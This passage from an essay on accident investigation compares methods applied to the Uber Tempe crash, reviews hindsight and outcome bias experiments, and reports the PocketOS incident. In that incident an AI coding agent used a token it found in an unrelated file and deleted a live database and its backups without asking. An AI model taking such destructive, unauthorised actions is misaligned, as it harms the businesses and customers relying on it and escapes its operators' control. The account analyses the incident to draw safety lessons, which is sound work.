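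Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) uses three networks, covering tasks, information, and people and other agents. The team classed 9 of the 16 tasks, 8 of the 26 pieces of information and 5 of the 19 agents as "broken nodes", meaning that they had performed poorly. For example, the information on the no-crossing sign had not reached the pedestrian, and the car had not monitored whether its operator was alert. An EAST analysis starts with an AcciMap, so these two of the eight analyses were not independent.

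STAMP-CAST applies Leveson's theory of safety as control. The analyst draws the hierarchy of organisations that should have kept the system safe and checks each level for missing limits, badly executed actions and missing feedback. At the top, the team noted that Volvo had allowed Uber to disable its braking and that there were no international standards for safe vehicle automation. Below that, governments had no rules for testing automated cars, and the city had laid decorative paving that looked like a pedestrian crossing. Uber's training had not prevented operators from using their phones or engineers from disabling the brakes.

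For the AcciMap, the team first mapped 19 actors who shared responsibility for safety. They then placed 39 decisions, actions and events on levels running from international bodies down to equipment, and joined them with arrows. They wrote a full list of recommendations, 21 in all, only for this analysis. The table's remedies for the other seven methods are inferences from the findings.

| Method | System levels covered, out of six | Remedies the findings suggest |
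|---|---|---|
| STEP | 4 | Keep phones away from operators; leave the Volvo's braking on |
| Fault tree | 4 | Leave the braking on; warn operators earlier; shorten shifts |
| Bow-Tie | 3 | Repair the defence against each threat, such as street lighting |
| HFACS | 4 | Assess risks before testing; give the operator fewer tasks |
| FRAM | 4 | Warn the operator when the software cannot classify an object |
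| EAST | 5 | Monitor the operator's alertness; make the sign easier to see |
| STAMP-CAST | 6 | Regulate road tests; restrict changes to safety systems |
| AcciMap | 6 | 21 measures, from international standards to putting phones in the glovebox |

Stanton and colleagues based the number of levels for each method on what it usually covers and explicitly tells analysts to examine, rather than counting the levels in the eight diagrams. They credit STEP with four levels, which is puzzling because elsewhere they describe it as leaving out workplace, management, regulatory and government factors.

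All eight analyses include where Herzberg crossed, the disabled braking, and the operator's phone use or inattention. They differ mainly in which higher-level factors they add. From the STEP chart alone, Uber could have decided to ban phones more firmly and switch the Volvo's braking back on. Arizona officials would have found a reason to change the state's rules in the AcciMap or the STAMP-CAST diagram, but not in the STEP chart.

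But a broader method did not always produce a longer list of useful remedies. Ten of the 21 AcciMap recommendations repeat three proposals at different levels: rules for vehicle automation, rules for testing it on roads, and permits for those tests. None of the 21 covers equipment to monitor whether the operator is paying attention, although the team had identified its absence in their own EAST analysis. Uber installed such equipment after the crash. The two methods together therefore support a better set of remedies than AcciMap alone, as advocates of combining methods would expect.

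### How AcciMap came first

Stanton and colleagues rated the methods on four sets of criteria and recommended AcciMap. One set was the six system levels, all of which were covered by both AcciMap and STAMP-CAST. Another was seven principles about how accidents arise, for example that they have several contributing factors and that systems drift towards danger under economic pressure. AcciMap met six of the seven principles, Bow-Tie four and FRAM three, while most of the others met five.

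Both sets come from the work of Jens Rasmussen, the Danish safety researcher who created AcciMap. Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that AcciMap's score on the seven principles is perhaps unsurprising. Investigators who accept Rasmussen's theory have good reason to want a method that fits it, but the scores cannot show that the theory is right or that investigators who follow it prevent more deaths. The stated purpose of Stanton's guide is to bring systems thinking to the analysis of road collisions, so a method built around a single chain of events was unlikely to score highest.

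AcciMap tied with fault trees for first place on methodological criteria. The team had little or no information on the reliability and validity of most of the methods, though they regard these as arguably the most important criteria. They also warn that different analysts may produce different AcciMaps because the method has no fixed categories. They recommended AcciMap before anyone had established its reliability or validity for this use, and they call for studies of both.

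The fourth set covered practical matters such as ease of use, training and the time an analysis takes. The team rated these themselves, using their expertise and their experience of doing the eight analyses. Previous practice with a method could easily have made it seem simpler. Self-interest is a less convincing explanation for the result, because Stanton helped create the version of EAST in the comparison and it did not win.

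The team also cite earlier comparisons in support of AcciMap, including Underwood and Waterson's study of the Grayrigg derailment. That study supports AcciMap less strongly than the citation implies, because Underwood and Waterson also found the Swiss cheese model workable.

As in the earlier comparisons, one team carried out all the analyses, which probably helps to explain why the lower parts of the diagrams are so alike. The study shows most clearly what each method can represent. It is much weaker evidence that an ordinary police investigator using an AcciMap would find 39 factors, or the right ones.

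### One probable cause and six recommendations

The NTSB ends its investigations by determining a "probable cause". For Tempe, this was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. The NTSB added that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, overseeing operators ineffectively and lacking measures against automation complacency, the loss of vigilance that develops when people monitor a machine that seldom fails. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the impaired pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight as contributing factors.

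The 19 findings in the same report have a different emphasis. Eleven concern Uber's technology, staffing or safety management, and three concern state or federal regulation. Two concern the operator's attention, one concerns the pedestrian, and the remaining two cover factors that did not contribute to the harm, such as the emergency response. One finding about the operator describes her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency". The probable cause statement omits the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian and the one-second pause in braking.

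In *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, Green calls it astonishing that the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause after so much discussion of why people are bad at such monitoring. The NTSB's report doesn't formally define "probable cause". Green suspects that the NTSB follows an old convention in transport safety of calling the event just before an accident its probable cause and earlier conditions contributing factors. This would explain why the NTSB ranked Uber's decision to remove the second operator, made months before, below the operator's glance at a phone. It doesn't fully explain the ranking, because Herzberg also crossed in the last few seconds and the NTSB treated that only as a contributing factor.

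Green and the NTSB also disagree about what would have happened with an attentive operator. The NTSB calculated that such an operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Green argues that some normal drivers would have hit her anyway, and that nobody could have stayed attentive through 73 circuits of the same route. Even if an attentive operator would have stopped in time, Uber had little reason to expect attention from a person alone in a car that nearly always drove itself. Green too selects a main cause, describing Herzberg's own behaviour as probably the major one.

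The format makes it easy for a reader to conclude that the operator is the whole explanation. The NTSB's web page on the case has the same title as the full report, but its "What We Found" section gives the probable cause and the contributing factors and none of the 19 findings. The section's first sentence assigns no legal blame, but a journalist who wants a single cause for a headline will find the operator there. Anyone who counts accidents by probable cause would also record Tempe as a case of human inattention.

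It is harder to argue that the format led to the operator's prosecution. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But Stanton and colleagues drew their Bow-Tie diagram before the NTSB had finished, and it already lists among the consequences that the police were considering whether she should be prosecuted. By then the police had examined her phone use and the video from the car. The NTSB also states that it does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. Green thinks the words "probable cause" imply blame all the same. People may read them that way, but the police were investigating Vasquez well before the NTSB chose its wording.

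The format had still less effect on the remedies. The letters that the NTSB (2019) sent in December 2019 divided its six recommendations among four organisations:

- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets federal vehicle standards, received two. It was to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated cars on public roads, and to evaluate them.
- Arizona received two, asking it to require applications for such tests and to have experts review them before it granted a permit.
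- The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators received one, asking it to encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber received one, asking it to finish introducing its safety management system.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it addressed all six of its recommendations to companies and public authorities. None proposed a stricter ban on phones, which Uber had already prohibited. The investigators had evidently looked well beyond the operator's inattention.

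The NTSB's recommendations also resemble the upper part of the AcciMap list. Both call for a review or permit before road tests, and both ask the company to manage its risks more thoroughly. The two led to similar advice even though the NTSB investigation ended with a single probable cause and the AcciMap analysis was designed to avoid one. This counts against the claim that the choice of framework determines what gets fixed, at least when investigators have the resources to study the whole organisation. They did differ in detail. The AcciMap list asks the city to improve lighting and fence off places where people are tempted to cross, while the NTSB made no recommendation to the city. By the time of the final report, the city had replaced the paved path with rocks and added more signs.

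The six recommendations also leave out most of the technical changes that might have saved Herzberg, because Uber had already made them. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, the company had put two people back in each car, arranged for the Volvo's braking system to stay on, and changed how its software predicted people's movements. The recommendations alone are therefore a poor guide to what people fixed because of the crash.

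### What later evidence changed

Stanton and colleagues had to work with early information, and several details turned out to be wrong or incomplete. These errors and gaps, rather than the choice of method, explain some of the differences between the eight analyses and the NTSB's report.

| Question | Facts used in the eight analyses | NTSB's final report |
|---|---|---|
| Was the road lit? | No roadway lighting | Five of six nearby street lights worked and lit the crossing well enough |
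| Did the software recognise a pedestrian? | Yes, at the third attempt | No, never |
| Why did the car not brake hard? | It called on emergency braking that engineers had disabled | Uber's software paused its own braking, then planned only a gradual slowdown |
| Why was the Volvo's braking off? | Engineers feared erratic driving caused by false obstacles | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands |
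| Did guidance on road testing exist? | No standards | An engineering body, SAE International, had issued guidelines in 2015 that covered operator training and oversight |

Correcting these facts would change parts of the analyses whichever method the analyst used. The AcciMap recommendation to improve the lighting loses much of its support if the operator could have seen Herzberg by the existing lights. The AcciMap recommendation to "leave safety systems intact" still makes sense, but it requires engineering work, because Uber had to move its own radars to a different frequency and agree with Volvo which system's braking commands would take priority.

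The distinction between the Volvo's braking system and Uber's matters most. The early account treated them as one, so the obvious fix was to switch the Volvo's braking back on. The final report shows that Uber also had to change its own software. An analyst with only the early facts could have included the disabled brakes in a fault tree, a Bow-Tie diagram or an AcciMap, but would have missed the software's one-second pause with any of these methods.

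The software's treatment of people outside crosswalks is a similar case. The eight analyses record that it had trouble classifying Herzberg, which suggests better object recognition as the remedy. They do not mention that it discarded her earlier positions whenever the classification changed, or that Uber had not designed it to account for such crossings. Those facts would show an engineer that the software might have predicted her path even without a stable classification. Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and removed the pause. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is not the strongest evidence, because Uber was testing its own repair, but the mechanism is plausible.

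The choice of method still matters when better facts are available. A STEP chart that included every detail of the software would describe the last six seconds much more accurately and still have no place for Arizona's rules. The software's faults were visible only in Uber's data, but the early sources already covered the permit dispute that had led Uber to move its tests from California to Arizona. To include that dispute, an analyst needed a method with room for it more than a better source.

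One conclusion from the STAMP-CAST analysis shows how the two interact. Stanton and colleagues found that the failures mainly involved control rather than feedback. The NTSB later learned that cameras had filmed Uber's operators but that supervisors rarely watched the recordings. In checks between April 2017 and February 2018, supervisors identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Managers therefore knew that some operators were using their phones and could have found out how many, so the lack of regular checks was a serious failure of feedback. STAMP-CAST has a category for such failures, but Stanton and colleagues had little evidence to put in it before the NTSB obtained Uber's records.

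## Experiments on judging decisions after the outcome is known

Every investigator of the Swedish hospital death and the Tempe crash knew from the start that someone had died. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome affects judgement, mainly by giving people the same facts with different endings. If this knowledge shifts most people's judgement in the same direction, adding a fault tree to an AcciMap will not correct the error, because whoever draws the two diagrams knows how the event ended.

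### One war with four endings

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) describes the first experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency, once an outcome is known, to overstate how foreseeable it was. Students at two Israeli universities read a passage of about 150 words and considered four ways the events could have ended. One passage was about the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, another was about a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two were about patients in psychotherapy. Fischhoff chose events obscure enough that the students would not know the real endings.

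He divided the readers of each passage at random into five groups. One group read only the passage. Each of the other four also read a final sentence that gave one of the outcomes as the true one, so three of these four groups received a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been in the light of the passage, and rated how relevant each fact in it was. For the Gurkha war, 100 English-speaking students whom Fischhoff had recruited individually, 20 to a group, gave these average estimates:

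| Outcome | Students with no ending | Students who read that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the four passages, and in all of them students gave an outcome a higher probability if they believed it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points. Only 2.1% of the students who had read an ending gave it a probability of 100%.

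The endings also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the Gurkha passage was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". A class of Hebrew-speaking students read the passage and rated each fact's relevance on a seven-point scale. This fact was rated 4.28 by students given no ending, 5.78 by those who believed the British had won, and 4.11 by those who believed the Gurkhas had won. An investigator makes the same kind of judgement when deciding which facts belong in a report.

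In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and had to answer as they would have done without it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had seen no ending. In a third, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere who did not know the ending had answered. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Neither reduction from the original 10.8 points was statistically significant. The third task is the closest to that of an investigator, who has to work out what a nurse or a test driver could have expected at the time.

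Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found a gap between the two groups of 0.60 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, publicly registered their method in advance and tested 431 people in Brazil. They found no significant difference, and d was 0.12 when they pooled all their comparisons. The other failed replication, by Pinto (2024), shares the Seda study's unusual focus on depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words, so it may not be independent evidence.

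The wider literature points to a real but modest effect. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. If people's estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of those who do not. In an earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (1991), Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found a correlation of 0.17, which they called small. But that converts to a d of about 0.35, close to the 2004 average.

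For accident investigators the figure may be lower still, because Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects with general-knowledge questions than with real events or case histories. Blank and colleagues (2026), whom Rubin quotes in an essay on preregistration, found no sign that fixing a study's plan in advance protects researchers from hindsight bias, and concluded that the generality of the bias "has been overestimated". An individual investigator may therefore show little of it, but even a modest shift in one direction would distort a count of causes across thousands of reports.

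### Misremembered, inevitable or foreseeable

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish three forms of the bias that earlier experiments often treated as one. People may misremember their own forecast ("I said it would happen"), come to see the event as inevitable ("It had to happen"), or believe they could have foreseen it ("I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs think each form has partly different origins, though they describe the evidence for this as sparse.

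An outside investigator usually has no earlier forecast to misremember, but a witness may. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Similarly, a nurse who tells an investigator "I always had doubts about that chatbot" may be sincere but wrong. A message the nurse sent before the accident would be much better evidence of what the nurse thought at the time.

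A sense of inevitability mostly affects the search for causes. An investigator who thinks the accident had to happen has little reason to look for other ways events could have gone, or for the role of luck. Foreseeability matters most when a report judges people, because saying "they should have known" implies that they could have. Roese and Vohs define foreseeability as a belief about one's own ability to predict, but the students in Fischhoff's third experiment overestimated what strangers could have predicted just as readily as what they themselves could have.

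### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. It can occur even when everyone agrees on how likely the outcome was. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) isolated the bias by giving participants the probabilities. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to operate, and the man recovered in one version of the case and died in the other.

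Twenty students rated the decision in each of 15 medical cases on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). They were told to judge the thinking behind the decision. A physician's decision to operate on a heart patient scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the risk was 8% in both versions. Across all the matched cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the decision turned out well. The outcome made no real difference in one pair, where the physician had ordered a worthless test before treating a foot infection.

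Twenty students is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person read only one ending. The effect was large (d between 0.77 and 1.1), and even people who said that outcomes should not count in such a judgement were influenced by them (d = 0.64). On this evidence, outcome bias replicates better than Fischhoff's second experiment.

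Professionals show the effect too. In Caplan, Posner and Cheney's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (1991), 112 practising anaesthetists judged the care given in 21 real cases in which something had gone wrong. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Each anaesthetist saw only one version of each case and did not know the purpose of the study. The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was made permanent and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was made temporary. Severity had a significant effect on ratings in 15 of the 21 cases.

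These anaesthetists had no stated probabilities, so the result may combine both biases. A permanent injury may have made the danger look more obvious and the care look worse. The distinction hardly matters to readers of incident reports, since the same care gets a worse rating either way.

The bias can make reviewers look more reliable. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* summarises a talk by Cheney that described related work with pairs of reviewers. The reviewers in each pair agreed only slightly about the standard of care when the injury was temporary, but fairly well when it was permanent. Part of the better agreement could arise because reviewers were more likely to condemn the care when the injury was permanent. A database editor who checked only whether reviewers agreed might then trust the judgments of severe cases most.

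The Tempe crash shows how hard it can be to tell outcome bias from a legitimate response to harm. Uber dismissed or retrained the operators it had earlier caught breaking the phone rule, whereas Rafaela Vasquez faced a criminal charge. Baron and Hershey accept that punishing worse outcomes more heavily can make sense, for example to set a precedent. But if another operator had watched a show in the same way on the same kind of road, that decision would have been no better than hers, even if nobody died.

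### How a report passes hindsight to its readers

Readers of a report usually learn of the harm in its title or first line, and the rest explains it. Investigators tend to work backwards from the harm, which fault trees and chains of events encourage. Fischhoff compares this with solving a maze from the exit, which can hide all the places where someone coming from the entrance could have got lost. Printing the timeline in forward order does not restore any wrong turns the investigator has left out. Roese and Vohs conclude that hindsight bias grows with the quality of the story, so a smooth account makes the problem worse.

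This selection distorts accounts of warnings most. Fischhoff's book *Judgment and Decision Making* traces his interest in the subject partly to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the attack on Pearl Harbor, in which the American naval commander was blamed for missing signals that had been buried in noise. A report that includes only the signals that turned out to be true gives its readers a much easier task than the commander had. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark for finding bias in news stories with language models, lists the "selective citation of early warnings" among the signs of hindsight bias. Its definition exempts retrospective accounts that acknowledge how uncertain the situation was.

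Suppose the invented hospital's chatbot sometimes displays the alert "check dose". In one year the nurses dismiss all 200 comparable alerts they see. Nothing happens after 199 of them, but after one a child receives an adult dose and falls ill. When the nurse dismissed that alert, dismissing such alerts had never led to harm. The incident report correctly states that the nurse dismissed a warning shortly before the child fell ill, so to its reader the nurse had a choice between heeding a warning and harming a child.

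The full count changes the picture:

- the chance of harm after an alert was 1 in 200, or 0.5%;
- a nurse who expected no harm each time would have been right 199 times, or 99.5% of the time;
- if a pharmacist needed 15 minutes to check each alert, preventing this one injury would have taken 50 hours of work, assuming that the check always caught the error.

The hospital might decide that it is worth spending 50 hours to keep a child out of intensive care, and make the check compulsory. That decision would be sound even though dismissing the alert was ordinary. The report's wording leads to a different remedy, because readers who believe that one nurse ignored an obvious warning will want to retrain the nurse. If they knew about the other 199 alerts, they might ask for a better alert instead.

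This calculation depends on which alerts count as "comparable". If only four of the 200 alerts concerned this painkiller and a small child, the chance of harm in that narrower group was 1 in 4, and dismissing the alert looks reckless. An investigator who knows the outcome can always narrow the group until the warning seems decisive. The fair group is the one the nurse could have picked out at the time, which is the group of four if the alert displayed the drug and the child's weight, or all 200 if it displayed only "check dose".

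Investigators also need a record of alerts that were not followed by harm, which incident databases rarely provide. The dismissed alert that preceded the overdose would qualify for the AI Incident Database, but the other 199 would not. A researcher who searched the database for ignored warnings might find hundreds of cases like this one, but could not tell from those entries how often an ignored warning leads to harm.

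### When an outcome is fair evidence

A good objection to much of this research is that outcomes are evidence, and a person who refused to learn from them would be foolish. Fischhoff and Beyth give an example themselves. Someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue, putting each one back. The first four are two red and two blue, which suggests a 50% chance of blue. The fifth is blue, so the estimate should rise, to about 57% if every mixture seemed equally likely at the start.

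One draw therefore justifies a rise of seven points, not far from the 10.8 in Fischhoff's first experiment. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won may have reasonably concluded that the Gurkhas had been stronger than the passage suggested. Fischhoff concedes that some of the shift could be learning of this kind, and that nobody can establish the true probability of a unique war. In his later experiments, participants estimated how people who had not been told the outcome would answer, and Fischhoff could compare these estimates with such people's actual answers. Those results are harder to explain as learning, because learning more about the Gurkhas is no reason to think that others already knew it.

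Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which an outcome is fair evidence about decisions. In the first, the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. For example, a space shuttle accident is a reasonable first sign of bad decisions and a good reason to open an inquiry. In the second, similar decisions will recur and the odds are uncertain, as with the urn. Neither situation applies to the heart operation, where the students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, including the 8% risk.

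Roese and Vohs distinguish between using new knowledge to make present decisions and using it to judge past ones. If a recent X-ray shows a tumour, a physician should use it to treat the patient, but it is a mistake to use it to argue that a colleague should have seen the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looked normal.

Investigators can legitimately update on an outcome when they are deciding what to do next, or when the outcome suggests facts they have not yet uncovered. They show bias when they assume people knew something that only the harm revealed, or when they mark a decision down for its result despite already knowing everything the decision-maker knew. The fatal crash in Tempe was a good reason to examine Uber's removal of the second operator. Once the NTSB had Uber's records, the right basis for judging that decision was what managers could have known about lone operators when they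 made it.

### What reduces the effect

Fischhoff's second experiment showed that telling people to disregard the outcome does little to reduce hindsight bias. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not, on average, report smaller effects than other studies. That average covers many techniques, so one of them could still work.

Roese and Vohs think the most promising technique is to ask people for other causal explanations of what happened. This fits Fischhoff's account of how the bias arises: people absorb the outcome into everything else they know and then struggle to imagine events going differently. An investigator could write down how the same shift might have ended harmlessly, and which facts in the file would then have seemed important. But the pooled result gives no reason to expect an hour of this to remove the bias.

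Seeing a decision with both outcomes may reduce outcome bias. Baron and Hershey showed each student each decision with both outcomes, placed far apart in the questionnaire. Students gave equal ratings in 46% of the pairs, and many said they had remembered their first rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues, who showed each person only one outcome, found a larger effect. The two studies also differed in their participants and in how they calculated the effect, so this comparison is only suggestive.

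Hiding the outcome is the most direct remedy, because reviewers cannot be swayed by what they do not know. When Caplan and colleagues asked anaesthetists to rate cases, changing only the injury moved the share of "appropriate" ratings by about 30 points. However, no group judged the cases without an outcome, so the study did not test blind review itself. Hiding the outcome is also difficult in practice. A reviewer who receives a file from an accident investigation already knows that something went wrong, and an entry about resuscitation would reveal how badly. The method would work better if the file were mixed with others from uneventful shifts.

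### Language models as analysts

After finishing a task, an AI agent may write a short postmortem, saving a lesson to a memory that it reads before the next task. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether bad luck leads to bad advice in such lessons. In each of 256 invented tasks, such as sending invoices, an agent could use either of two tools. A log of past runs showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. In the key condition, the agent chose the tool with the better record, but the tool failed by chance. A language model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model read the lesson, the full log and the last result, and chose a tool for the next run.

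Across 11 models, the fresh session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time with the lesson and 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note in its place. The log was identical in both conditions, so the lesson added no evidence about the tools. The rate with the lesson varied widely by model. It was 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max and zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect, and the models nearly always went back to the better one.

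Not all of the 11.6% is error. Most of the effect came from tasks where the log had no information on whether failures were independent of each other, so a model could reasonably infer that the tool might still be broken. The effect was 18.1 percentage points in those tasks, compared with 4.2 in tasks where each failure was logged as a one-off.

Part of the problem may lie in the instructions, which play the role of a report form. Nakayashiki used those of a published memory system, ReasoningBank, which gives the model one set after a success and another after a failure. The set for failures asks for recovery procedures, and so presupposes that something needs to change. Nakayashiki tried two alternatives:

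| Instructions for writing the lesson | Worse tool chosen after a chance failure |
|---|---|
| Original | 11.6% |
| Original, plus a note to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome | 7.5% |
| One set for successes and failures, with the option to say that nothing needs to change | 3.1% |

The last version differs from the original in two ways, so the experiment cannot show which change helped. Neither alternative made much difference for one model, Mistral Large 4. The tasks were artificial and the choice was always between two tools, but the results are still unusually direct evidence that the wording of a form can change what someone does next.

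The experiment measured choices rather than opinions about what people should have foreseen. For evidence on such opinions, Nakayashiki cites a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues repeated an experiment on legal responsibility with language models and found much larger hindsight effects than in people. Models also perform much better when they can see how a case unfolded. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) compares models that had to choose which medical evidence to gather with the same models looking back over a completed case, with the diagnosis removed. In one comparison, they diagnosed 33.1% of cases correctly while gathering evidence and 73.5% with the whole case in view. This improvement comes from having more information and is not a bias. But a company would be showing hindsight bias if it gave a model the complete log of an incident, saw it pick out the decisive entry, and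 concluded that the staff on duty should have spotted it too.

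## The deleted PocketOS database and the choice of a cause

Even an investigator with no hindsight bias would have to choose which of several true causes to report. In April 2026 a small software company, PocketOS, lost its live database. Its founder, its hosting company, a law firm and many others soon published explanations. They agreed on most of the events but not on the cause.

### What happened on 24 April

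PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent in Cursor, an AI code editor. Railway, a hosting company, stored the data. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) dates the deletion to Friday 24 April.

Crane described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system separate from production, the live version. When it ran into mismatched credentials, it looked for an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file, where Crane had stored it for adding and removing web domains. The agent used the token to send Railway the command "volumeDelete", and Railway deleted the volume,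 or storage unit, that held the production data. Aquino adds that the volume had the same name in staging and production. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the data by Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

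Crane had also asked the agent why it deleted the volume. It responded with what he called a confession, listing the rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on an interview with Crane, warns that such an explanation may have no causal connection to what happened. The session log is better evidence of what the agent did, though it may not show why the agent did it.

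Several accounts contain mistakes or disputed claims that affect who looks responsible:

- Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, and Leib calls Cursor a Railway product. In fact Anysphere makes Cursor, Anthropic supplied the model, and Railway supplied the hosting.
- Priebe (2026), in *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, an article from the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, calls the command "unauthenticated". It carried a valid token. If Railway had not required one, the stored token would have been irrelevant.
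- Crane writes that customers cannot limit Railway's tokens by environment or by operation. Railway's *Public API* describes a token for a single environment, such as staging, so he is wrong about environments. But none of the three types that customers can create in the dashboard is limited to one kind of operation, such as changing domains.
- Crane writes that Railway kept the backups inside the volume. Railway's *Backups* warns only that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account, explains that the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable, while Railway held separate "disaster backups" offsite.

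Railway's support had not made it easy to learn that those offsite copies existed. Ten days before the deletion, its support bot told a user that Railway had no such snapshots beyond the backups customers set up themselves (mihaelgirotto01-ai, 2026, *Volume accidentally overwritten*). More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether Railway could recover the data.

### The available "if only" statements

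Each condition that contributed to the outage supports a statement that begins "if only", and each statement points to a different remedy.

| If only… | Remedy |
|---|---|
| the agent had asked before deleting anything | Train and instruct agents to ask |
| Cursor had held the command until a person approved it | Require approval for destructive commands |
| Crane had not left the token in a file | Keep credentials where agents cannot read them |
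| the token had permitted only domain changes | Offer tokens limited by operation |
| Railway had delayed the deletion or asked for confirmation | Add a delay or a confirmation step |
| the backups had survived the volume | Separate the backups, or delay their deletion too |
| PocketOS had kept a recent copy elsewhere | Have customers make independent backups |
| Railway had found its offsite copies on Friday | Publish and rehearse a recovery procedure |

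Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the design of the backups. He demanded confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens with narrower permissions, separate backups, published recovery times, and safety rules that the connected systems enforce. He advised other founders to check their tokens and backups, but he did not count his own storage of the token among the failures. He said Railway had never warned him what the token could do.

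Cooper said a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token had called an old endpoint (an address to which programs send commands) that lacked Railway's usual delay. Abdelwahab conceded more, writing that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest kind the easiest to get and that the company would review it. Railway also changed the endpoint so that customers have 48 hours to undo a deletion.

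Priebe blamed "governance" and listed four failures: the token's excessive rights, the lack of confirmation, the backups, and the lack of human approval. ServiceNow blamed the architecture around the model. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Many people online blamed Crane, and one such verdict, "It's entirely this guy's fault", gave Baba Aissa (2026) the headline *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*.

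Cursor's side is the hardest to reconstruct. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment and printed no reply from either. In its general documentation, Cursor says that terminal commands need a person's approval by default and that users who turn on automatic approval accept the risk. According to a separate Cursor guide, the default in version 3.6 and later is an automatic review, in which a language model allows or blocks some commands. Crane doesn't say in his post which setting he used. If he had turned approval off, the remedy might be a stricter default, but if approval was on and the command ran anyway, Cursor had a fault to repair.

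### Why the but-for test cannot choose

Lawyers and philosophers often test for a cause by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the condition in question. If removing the condition would have prevented the harm, it passes. In simplified form, the PocketOS outage required five conditions:

outage = agent sends the command AND it can reach a token AND the token permits deletion AND Railway deletes at once AND nobody can quickly restore a recent copy

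If any one of these had been absent, there would have been no long outage, so all five pass the test. The fault tree for the Tempe crash had the same structure, with AND gates throughout. The test still excludes some things, such as the agent's confession, which came after the data was gone. But when harm requires A, B and C, the test gives all three the same status, so an investigator who reports only one must have chosen it for some other reason.

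The causes an investigator lists also depend on how they describe the harm. A separate backup would not have prevented the deletion, but it could have prevented most of the 30-hour outage. An investigator will therefore list the lack of a separate backup as a cause only if they describe the harm as the outage.

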